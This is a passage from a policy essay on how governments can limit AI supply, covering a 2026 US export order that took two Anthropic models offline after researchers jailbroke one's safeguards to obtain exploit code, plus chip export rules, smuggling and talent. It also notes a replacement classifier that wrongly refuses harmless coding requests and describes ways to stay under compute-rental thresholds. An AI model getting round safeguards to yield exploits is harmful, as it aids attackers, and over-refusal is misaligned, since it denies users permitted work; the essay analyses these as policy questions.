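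State ownership also lets a government limit supply sooner. Texas needed a new statute and nearly three years of litigation to get a secure quota for East Texas, and operators kept pumping in the meantime. A Norwegian ministry can decline to offer a block of seabed without a new statute or litigation. A permit law for AI could also save time if legislators passed it early enough, since New York's permit law let officials hold up fracking before the industry was established there.

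In the late 1950s, the Texas Railroad Commission cut oil production, but imports kept rising. Owning every oil field in the state would not have helped it with that problem.

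## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without an export licence. Within hours the company shut both models down for everyone. The government owned no part of Anthropic, its chips or its models, so the order is the clearest test so far of how much control a government can have over frontier AI without owning it.

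### From release to shutdown and back

Earlier that month President Trump had taken a much gentler approach. Under his executive order of 2 June, developers can offer the government "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Taking part is voluntary, and Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the White House disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

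Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners who use it to defend computer systems.

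Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both Sacks's account and Anthropic's.

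The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The directive to suspend access covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took the two models offline for everyone, while its older models stayed online.

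Talks the following Monday ended without an agreement, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter that partly restored access to Mythos 5. Organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, could use it again, as could Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

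Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was back online the next day. According to Sobhan, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic didn't keep its commitments.

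### How a letter created a licence requirement

The order of 12 June was an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, can use these private letters to tell a company that a particular export now needs a licence. They take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation would normally go through first.

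Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before issuing a wider public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received some as recently as 2025.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

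In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but calls a worldwide requirement covering every foreigner unprecedented. Anthropic needed a licence to serve an accountant in Toronto as well as Russian military intelligence.

### Whether using a model exports it

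BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. The rule makes some sense for knowledge, because people can take it home with them.

It fits reasonably well for an Anthropic employee who handles the model's weights, but much less well for a customer, who types a question and gets an answer but never receives the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as releasing the model's technology. BIS itself had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if the customer receives no technology or source code.

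The department could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting a huge number of the model's answers and training another model on them. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that Chinese developers do this to its models. The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code.

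Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, under which an answer that helps someone build or use a controlled hacking tool might itself be controlled technology. The customer does receive the answer, so this theory could justify restricting some of a model's answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

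Congress seems to have doubted that existing law reached this far. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of American technology, but it had not become law by mid-November. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

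### The government's reasons and the objections

IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Sacks said the jailbreak, a technique for bypassing the safeguards, made a cyber weapon operable. He accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

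Anthropic considered the finding minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model could reproduce the exploit code, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but researchers who have the Amazon report could check it by testing other models, which are widely available. If Anthropic is right, the order did very little to keep these capabilities from hackers.

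Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also rejects harmless coding requests more often. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

The company has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. But it objected that one narrow jailbreak had been enough to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and said that applying this standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

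Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, and asks whether the federal government can now switch off an American model whenever somebody finds a vulnerability in it.

Other critics suspected a political motive. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon later declared the company a supply-chain risk. EFF, a digital rights group, sees the June order as more punishment for a company the administration dislikes. Dean Ball, who briefly worked for the administration, couldn't tell whether the motive was punishment or extreme caution about national security, but called the order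 "cartoonish" either way. He pointed out that the same officials wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher who thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its technology was.

In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis thinks the government may have had a legitimate security concern, even if it overreacted, and that Europeans are wrong to see the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. But allies lost access whatever the motive. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, compare the allies' position with dependence on GPS. The United States kept the ability to deny other countries its satellite signals, and Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington.

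### OpenAI and the delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-5.6, without an order like the one Anthropic received. It had shown the government what the model could do, and on 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners. It told the government who they were and put off the full public launch. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

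Officials had asked OpenAI to do this two weeks after they forced Anthropic's best models offline. HSF Kramer reasonably asks how voluntary early access can be after the Anthropic order. A developer can turn down a request, but it is much less likely to do so if it thinks the same department might otherwise issue a similar order.

The GPT-5.6 delay may be a more important example of a supply lever than the Anthropic shutdown. The public had to wait for a model that was ready to launch, much as an oil company has to wait for a ministry to approve its development plan. But the delay depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and the 2 June order gave the government no power to require it.

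Anthropic has since promised to give officials earlier access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.

### Compared with refusing an extraction licence

Until the letter arrived, Anthropic could offer its models to foreigners without permission. Afterwards it needed a licence for two named models, and the restriction would stay in force until Lutnick changed his mind. The US government could now keep those two models off the market by doing nothing, as Norway can with its oil, but it gained no such power over other developers' models.

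The letter also came much later in the process than a refusal to license drilling. Anthropic had already trained its model and had released it three days earlier. The company kept the weights and remained free to train a successor.

Export law would be a poor tool for stopping that training. A company that trains a model in an American data centre, with American staff, doesn't export anything. Anthropic's one real obstacle was that its foreign employees couldn't use the new models for two weeks, which may have slowed its research a little. Rozenshtein warns that a lasting restriction on foreign staff would make it very hard for American developers to hire the people they need. Ball speculated that some people who fear AI could destroy humanity might welcome the order because it could slow development. It might, but a government that drives away foreign researchers could send them to its competitors.

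The shutdown was worldwide partly by accident. The government restricted foreigners' access, and Americans lost theirs too because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could keep serving Americans under a similar order. By contrast, an oil field that never gets a licence produces nothing for anyone. The shutdown also depended on Anthropic never having published the models' weights.

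Oil companies in Norway have published rules to follow, but Anthropic had none and had to negotiate its way out of the order. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted, standard process for judging the risks of frontier models and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. That leaves officials with emergency export controls and private pressure.

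This discretion let Commerce take two models offline in an evening, whereas Groningen took a decade to close. It also made the order easy to abandon, because Lutnick could end it with another letter, while France would need a new law to resume oil licensing. In practice the order worked as a bargaining tool. The government lifted it in exchange for promises about safeguards and cooperation, and the supply of AI soon returned to roughly its previous level.

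### The end of the control on model weights

The United States once had a more general export control on frontier models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the rule applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations and exempted published weights. BIS believed at the time that no existing model met these conditions.

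The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, but left it in the regulations for another 18 months. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed the control on weights. It also removed a related provision covering weights that foreign companies trained on certain American-controlled hardware, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rest of the November rule covers chips and remote access to them.

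The old control would have been closer to a permit system than the June letter was, because it had a published threshold and applied to every company. It still wouldn't have limited training, or use by Americans.

The department can still send "is informed" letters. The November rule adds a new power to send them, but National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes that power as covering chips and related items bound for data centres, not AI models. For models, the department would have to rely on the grounds it used in June. The 2018 act is still in force, and Lutnick explicitly kept the option of acting against Anthropic again. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that BIS has clear authority over remote access to chips without a new statute, and the same doubt would apply to a second letter about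 remote access to a model.

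## Whether chips and computing power can be kept within a government's reach

Norwegian oil stays under Norwegian waters until somebody pumps it out, so the state can put off a decision about it for decades. An AI chip, however, can be shipped abroad, and a customer on another continent can use it remotely. The United States has tried since October 2022 to keep the most advanced chips away from China, and its record is the best evidence of how far a government can control compute.

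### The November 2026 rule

The first controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips. In October 2023 BIS extended them to chips bound for those companies' operations in other countries. Renting the chips still seemed legal. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips as data centres there began selling computing time to Chinese customers. WilmerHale notes that selling computing time this way was consistent with BIS's earlier advice on cloud services.

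The interim final rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the "interim final" label let the department skip much of the usual process and take comments afterwards. BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

Under the rule, anyone who exports an advanced chip, or passes one on abroad, needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that provides more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in any of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

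The rule also applies to chips already installed in data centres. Suppose an operator in Malaysia bought its chips to serve local banks and later takes on a large Chinese customer. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, so the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in the original shipment. Norway, by contrast, licenses the extraction of oil but generally does not control what happens to the oil afterwards.

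The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of peak speed. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The threshold in H100s is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

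A Chinese company can rent up to 757 H100s from a data centre without triggering the requirement. Newer chips reach the limit sooner, at 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s. At 10^15 useful operations a second each, 757 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about 46 days, but a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take them 42 years.

The rule adds together the capacity of "linked data centres", which are sites that share computing work and copy data between them as a single system, even if their only connection is digital. A provider therefore can't avoid the rule by spreading one customer's chips over several buildings.

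Sellers must also find out how the foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't say, BIS presumes the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by hiring a middleman, because the rule covers customers outside China that train or provide models for a Chinese company.

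The US government now separately requires a licence to send advanced chips, whatever their intended use, to five countries where it sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month on what it shipped and to whom. The limit on serving Chinese customers still applies to them.

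Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Systems that only rank or recommend products and posts are exempt, although Katten points out that the rule's preamble seems to contradict this. BIS also claims that some earlier rentals were already illegal, because it reads the 2023 control as covering any data centre where a Chinese company used more than half the compute.

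China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The United States is claiming authority over what a Malaysian company does in Malaysia because the chips contain American technology. In practice, it can threaten to deny that company future chips, which will work as long as the company needs American ones.

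### Smuggling

Export controls govern the sale of a chip but don't track where it goes afterwards. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes using mobile networks to authorise chips, notes that investigators in recent cases worked out what had happened from shipping and payment records, months or years later.

The most careful public estimate of chip smuggling, from Epoch AI, has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 660,000 H100 chips) smuggled to China by the end of 2025. Epoch is 90 percent confident that the total was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median is an estimate of undocumented smuggling. The median equals roughly a third of China's AI compute and about 3 percent of the world's.

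Other evidence suggests large-scale smuggling. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stock figures implied about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs figures can differ for reasons other than smuggling, but this gap is very large.

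By November 2026 federal prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations since President Trump returned to office, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. In one of the larger cases, the Justice Department alleges that three people conspired to sell billions of dollars' worth of servers. In October agents arrested the owner of a California server business accused of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In another case, the department alleges that a defendant directed discussions about a story to get detained chips released.

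The allegations about Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, are harder to assess. Infobae's *Caso Nvidia* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* investigation that found Megaspeed's Malaysian unit had imported $4.6 billion of hardware from an American manufacturer in about a year. Much of the hardware allegedly went on to China. Police in Indonesia had earlier found server racks at a Megaspeed subsidiary with the processors missing.

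Megaspeed denies smuggling, and said in December 2025 that BIS, the Malaysian government and Nvidia had inspected it over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia called the smuggling claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked". But in November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments revealed a criminal investigation and said that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026). The departments referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

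The *New York Times* reported that the Malaysian unit kept receiving Nvidia chips for eight months after the listing. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. An oil field's location is easy to establish, but people still disagree about where these chips are, even after officials from two countries and the manufacturer have looked into it.

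### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can legally train AI models on Nvidia chips by using them remotely. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly this way, on chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, projects that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

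ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total, including rented chips, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A quarter of the central estimate is 700,000, close to Epoch's median for smuggling. The estimates use different methods and may cover different dates, so adding them would be unwise, but renting and smuggling could well be similarly important.

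Renting should be much easier to stop than smuggling, which puts chips out of reach once they cross the border. Rented chips stay in a known building, whose owner can cut off the customer in minutes and has a reason to do so, because it will want to buy more American chips. Chinese companies evidently took the threat seriously, since they were trying to secure capacity abroad before the rule came out, according to a Reuters report relayed by The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

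The rule leaves out data centres in the United States because their chips have not been exported. Carnegie thinks Chinese companies probably rent computing power there too, though less often, since the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home. CNAS (2026) noted in June that cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers. Data centre operators in Johor may now have to answer more questions about their Chinese customers than operators in Virginia do.

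### Chinese chips

The main reason to think the American position will last for several years is that Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory to ease by 2030, but by then the weaker performance of Huawei's chips will be the larger problem. Epoch expects them to trail Nvidia's by three to four years throughout the period, because Nvidia can use denser manufacturing processes than Huawei can. Chinese chips also come with unstable and poorly documented software, so Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

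BIS has also tried to slow this route. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risks breaking US export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*. The November rule makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers. But Washington has also relaxed some limits. A January 2026 rule allows licences to export some fairly advanced chips to China, as long as sales of a product there don't exceed half of its US sales.

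A lag of three or four years would protect an American lead, but it would do less to enforce a fixed ceiling on training, because by about 2030 Huawei would be making chips as good as Nvidia's current ones. Huawei's output could also grow while its share stayed small. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year. If Nvidia's output grows at that rate, 1 percent of it in 2028 will equal more than 6 percent of it in 2026.

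### Training spread over many sites

Developers normally train a large model in one place, or in a few places with very fast connections, because the chips have to exchange results after every training step. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a way around this called DiLoCo. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the groups combine their results. In tests on small models, eight groups did about as well as a normal run while communicating 500 times less.

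In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (pieces of text), with up to 112 H100s across three continents. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, the training took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about one seventeen-thousandth of a 10^27 FLOP run. This showed that the method works over ordinary internet connections, but not that it works at the size of a frontier model.

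*The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, cites research on the problems that such methods pose for regulators, including a possible gap in the November rule. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s from each of several unrelated providers and join them with its own software. It isn't obvious that the data centres would then count as "linked", since the providers would share nothing with one another. Training methods that need less communication would also make slow cables, which inspectors might use to prevent large training runs, less effective.

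A frontier run would still be hard to assemble from rentals that each stay just under the limit. Doing 10^27 FLOP in 116 days takes 100,000 H100s, or 133 such rentals, even if splitting the work lost no efficiency. Somebody would probably notice that many, but a run a hundredth of that size would need only two.

### Better algorithms and a fixed ceiling

Smugglers and cloud companies change who has access to chips, while better algorithms reduce the number of chips anyone needs. Researchers improve algorithms by finding network designs that learn more from each operation, choosing better training data, and better matching a model's size to the amount of data.

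*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared language models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested individual improvements and found that most of the efficiency gain depended on model size. The change from an older network design to the transformer helps large models far more than small ones. For small models, the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold gain over those 11 years, or at most about 1.5 times a year.

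Suppose a government sets a fixed ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. At the start, training a model at that ceiling in 116 days takes 100,000 H100s. The table shows how much more a developer could get from the same compute three years later, and how many H100s it would then take to match the original model in 116 days.

| Assumed pace of progress | Gain after three years | H100s needed to match the original model |
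|---|---|---|
| Small-model estimate (at most) | 3.5 times | 28,500 |
| Compute needed halves every 14 months | 6 times | 16,800 |
| Compute needed halves every 8 months | 23 times | 4,400 |
| Compute needed halves every 5 months | 147 times | 680 |

In the slowest case, the ceiling still largely works, because few organisations could quietly assemble 28,500 chips. In the central case, 4,400 H100s are equivalent by the rule's measure to 18 racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips, less than 2 percent of the smuggling that Epoch could document. In the fastest case, a Chinese company could rent enough computing power to match the original model without reaching the November rule's threshold.

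These figures are rough because they extend a trend measured only through 2023 and cover only the initial training of language models, leaving out later stages that have since become important. The small-model estimate may also understate progress at the frontier, since some improvements help mainly at large scale. The range is wide enough that a government that sets a ceiling for three years shouldn't assume it knows what the ceiling will permit.

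A government could instead lower the limit every year. At the central estimate, it would have to cut the limit from 10^27 to about 4 × 10^25 within three years to keep the permitted capability constant. That would bring many more companies under the rule, and each cut would idle chips that owners had bought when the limit was higher.

### Foreign customers and domestic developers

Neither the November rule nor the June order against Anthropic stops American companies from training larger models at home. Export law lets the American government control where chips go and, if the November rule survives in court, whom foreign data centres serve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which sets out what a "pause button" for AI would require, describes export controls as valuable because they work at the border and can prevent a dangerous build-up of compute.

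The controls may even increase the supply available to American developers. When the United States refuses to license a chip shipment to Malaysia, Nvidia can sell those chips to a buyer in Texas. The January rule on sales to China requires that exports not use factory capacity needed for American customers.

A government that wanted to limit its own developers could reuse much of the November rule, including its measure of computing power, its method for adding up linked sites and its requirement to know who is using the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that large compute providers report the location of their data centres to domestic regulators, and that governments track chips at home as well as abroad. Neither step would limit training unless Congress also required developers to get permission for training runs above some size.

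Domestic control would be easier, because owners would have little reason to smuggle chips out of legal American data centres and inspectors could visit without another country's consent. But if the government restricted only its own developers, a foreign competitor could use any of the routes described above to catch up. The government would therefore also need border controls that work better than they have so far.

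### Signs that control is lasting or fading

The first test will be the February 2027 deadline. If Southeast Asian data centres drop their large Chinese customers and Chinese developers take noticeably longer to release competitive models, the United States can control a chip well after selling it. If remote access still supplies a third of China's computing power at the end of 2027, as the Institute for Progress projected, the rule will have failed at its main purpose.

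The number of prosecutions is a poor measure of smuggling because it rises both when smuggling increases and when investigators get better at finding it. The share of China's compute that arrived illegally is more informative. If that share fell well below a third while China's legal and domestic supply stayed about the same, enforcement would probably be working. If it fell only because Huawei was producing far more, the United States would be losing control through Chinese production instead of smuggling. Huawei's output matters most, and if it rose much above 4 percent of Nvidia's by 2028, Epoch would have overestimated the memory shortage.

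For distributed training, the result to watch for is a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP over ordinary internet connections on chips belonging to many unrelated owners. That would be well over a hundred times the compute used in Prime Intellect's 2024 run.

Algorithmic progress can be measured by how long it takes a developer to match a frontier model with a tenth of its compute. The central estimate is about 27 months. If it regularly takes closer to four years, a ceiling on compute will work reasonably well with occasional adjustment. If it takes less than a year and a half, a government would have to keep lowering the ceiling until it covered clusters owned by universities and mid-sized companies. The measurement is valid only if the later developer hasn't used distillation to copy the earlier model.

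## Whether talent, data and model weights can be kept within a government's reach

A government that can't fully control chips might try to control the other things a developer needs: researchers, training data, or a finished model to copy. All of these are harder to keep in place than chips, and much harder than an oil field.

### Researchers

Many leading AI researchers in the United States grew up elsewhere. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) used a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 NeurIPS conference, one of the most selective in AI. At the time, 59 percent worked at American institutions and 11 percent at Chinese ones. Of those working in the United States, only 31 percent had taken their first degree there, and 27 percent had taken theirs in China. When other researchers repeated the analysis for the 2022 conference, the share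 working at American institutions had fallen to 42 percent and the share at Chinese ones had risen to 28 percent.

Most researchers who had already moved to the United States stayed. Of the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had studied in China and then moved to American institutions, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025 and ten had left for Chinese ones.

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, including an 80 percent drop in the last year, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). Chinese universities also keep more of their own graduates. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nine of the ten undergraduate institutions with the most authors at a 2025 conference were Chinese. Author counts like this one probably understate the American position, because leading American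 companies keep much of their best work secret.

The US government has strong legal powers over who may enter the country. A president can suspend the entry of foreigners by proclamation, and in September 2025 President Trump used this power to put a $100,000 charge on new H-1B visa petitions for skilled workers outside the country. A company that pays its top researchers millions of dollars can afford the charge, but a university usually can't. Researchers who stay abroad can work for a developer in another country, so the policy affects where AI research happens more than how much of it there is.

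The government has much less power over researchers who change jobs. California, where several leading developers are based, has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since 1872. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban them nationwide in 2024, but a Texas court blocked the rule and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. China allows them for up to two years if the former employer keeps paying compensation. Even where the agreements are valid, the employer decides whether to enforce them, so they give the state no direct control.

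Trade secret law bars departing employees from taking documents, but not from using their general skills. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. It is much harder to prosecute someone for remembering which experiments failed, even though that knowledge could save a new employer months of work and a lot of computing time.

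A few departures can therefore matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten researchers who left for China, has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. More recently, Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Neither could legally bring an American company's code or model with him, and both still needed chips when they arrived.

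### China's limits on travel

China has gone much further than the United States in trying to keep researchers at home. Selected AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, need official approval to travel abroad, according to a May 2026 Bloomberg report carried in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose them for their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer. By September, the spouses and children of some executives also needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and it isn't clear how many people the limits cover.

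A separate regulation, in force since 15 September 2026, allows outright exit bans on citizens who break technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The law firm Han Kun (2026) points out that a person's job or employer isn't sufficient grounds for a ban. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian is more worried about how officials will use the regulation, and told AFP that the offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

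The approval system is the closest thing in AI talent to an extraction licence. A researcher on the list can't leave until an official agrees, so the state can refuse by doing nothing. China has also used travel restrictions to regain control of a company. Manus, an AI firm that had moved from China to Singapore, agreed to be bought by Meta for $2 billion. The Chinese authorities reportedly barred two of its co-founders from leaving China during their investigation, and eventually ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

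But these limits don't reduce the supply of AI, because they keep researchers working in China's own industry. The limits could also drive some researchers away, since an ambitious engineer now has a reason to emigrate before becoming important enough to be listed.

To limit supply, a government would have to restrict the work itself. The United States did this in October 2022, when it required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make the most advanced chips. Some Americans left their jobs in China as a result. A similar rule for AI research at home would affect far more people and raise serious questions about free speech.

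### Data

Norway gives up a barrel of oil when it sells it, but a website that lets a developer copy its articles still has them all, as does everyone who copied them earlier. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* points out that checking, documenting and hosting a dataset still take time and money. A neglected dataset can become less useful even if nobody removes anything from it.

A state can't limit the supply of data by leaving it where it is if developers have already copied it. If a government took ownership of all the text on its country's websites tomorrow, developers at home and abroad would still have the copies they made last year. The government would have more control over material that nobody has copied yet, such as hospital records or future journalism.

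In most countries the main legal control over published text is copyright, which belongs to authors and publishers. American courts have so far made it a fairly weak restraint on training. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, which needs no permission, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files, but it didn't have to withdraw any model. The payment was less than a sixth of what the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

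Two days after Alsup's decision, another judge in the same district, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case. He stressed that the authors suing Meta had not shown that its models would damage the market for their books, and thought authors with better evidence would often win. In February 2025, a federal court in Delaware had already ruled against Ross Intelligence, which copied Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool.

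European courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of the works used to train it. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this infringed copyright. A week earlier the High Court in London had held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy, because it didn't store the photographs it was trained on. The Munich view would give copyright owners more power over supply, because they could ask a court to stop a company from offering the model itself.

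Some governments want to stop copyright owners from refusing to let AI developers use their work. In December 2025 a committee set up by India's government proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any work they had lawful access to, with no opt-out for authors. Developers would pay royalties once they earned money from their models. A government-appointed body would set the royalties and a central organisation would distribute them. The software industry association Nasscom dissented, preferring an exception for training that would let owners opt out.

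India's proposal would let the government set what developers pay for data, much like an oil royalty, but the government could not withhold the data as it could a drilling licence. A high enough royalty might discourage some companies, but the plan is meant to make training easier while paying authors.

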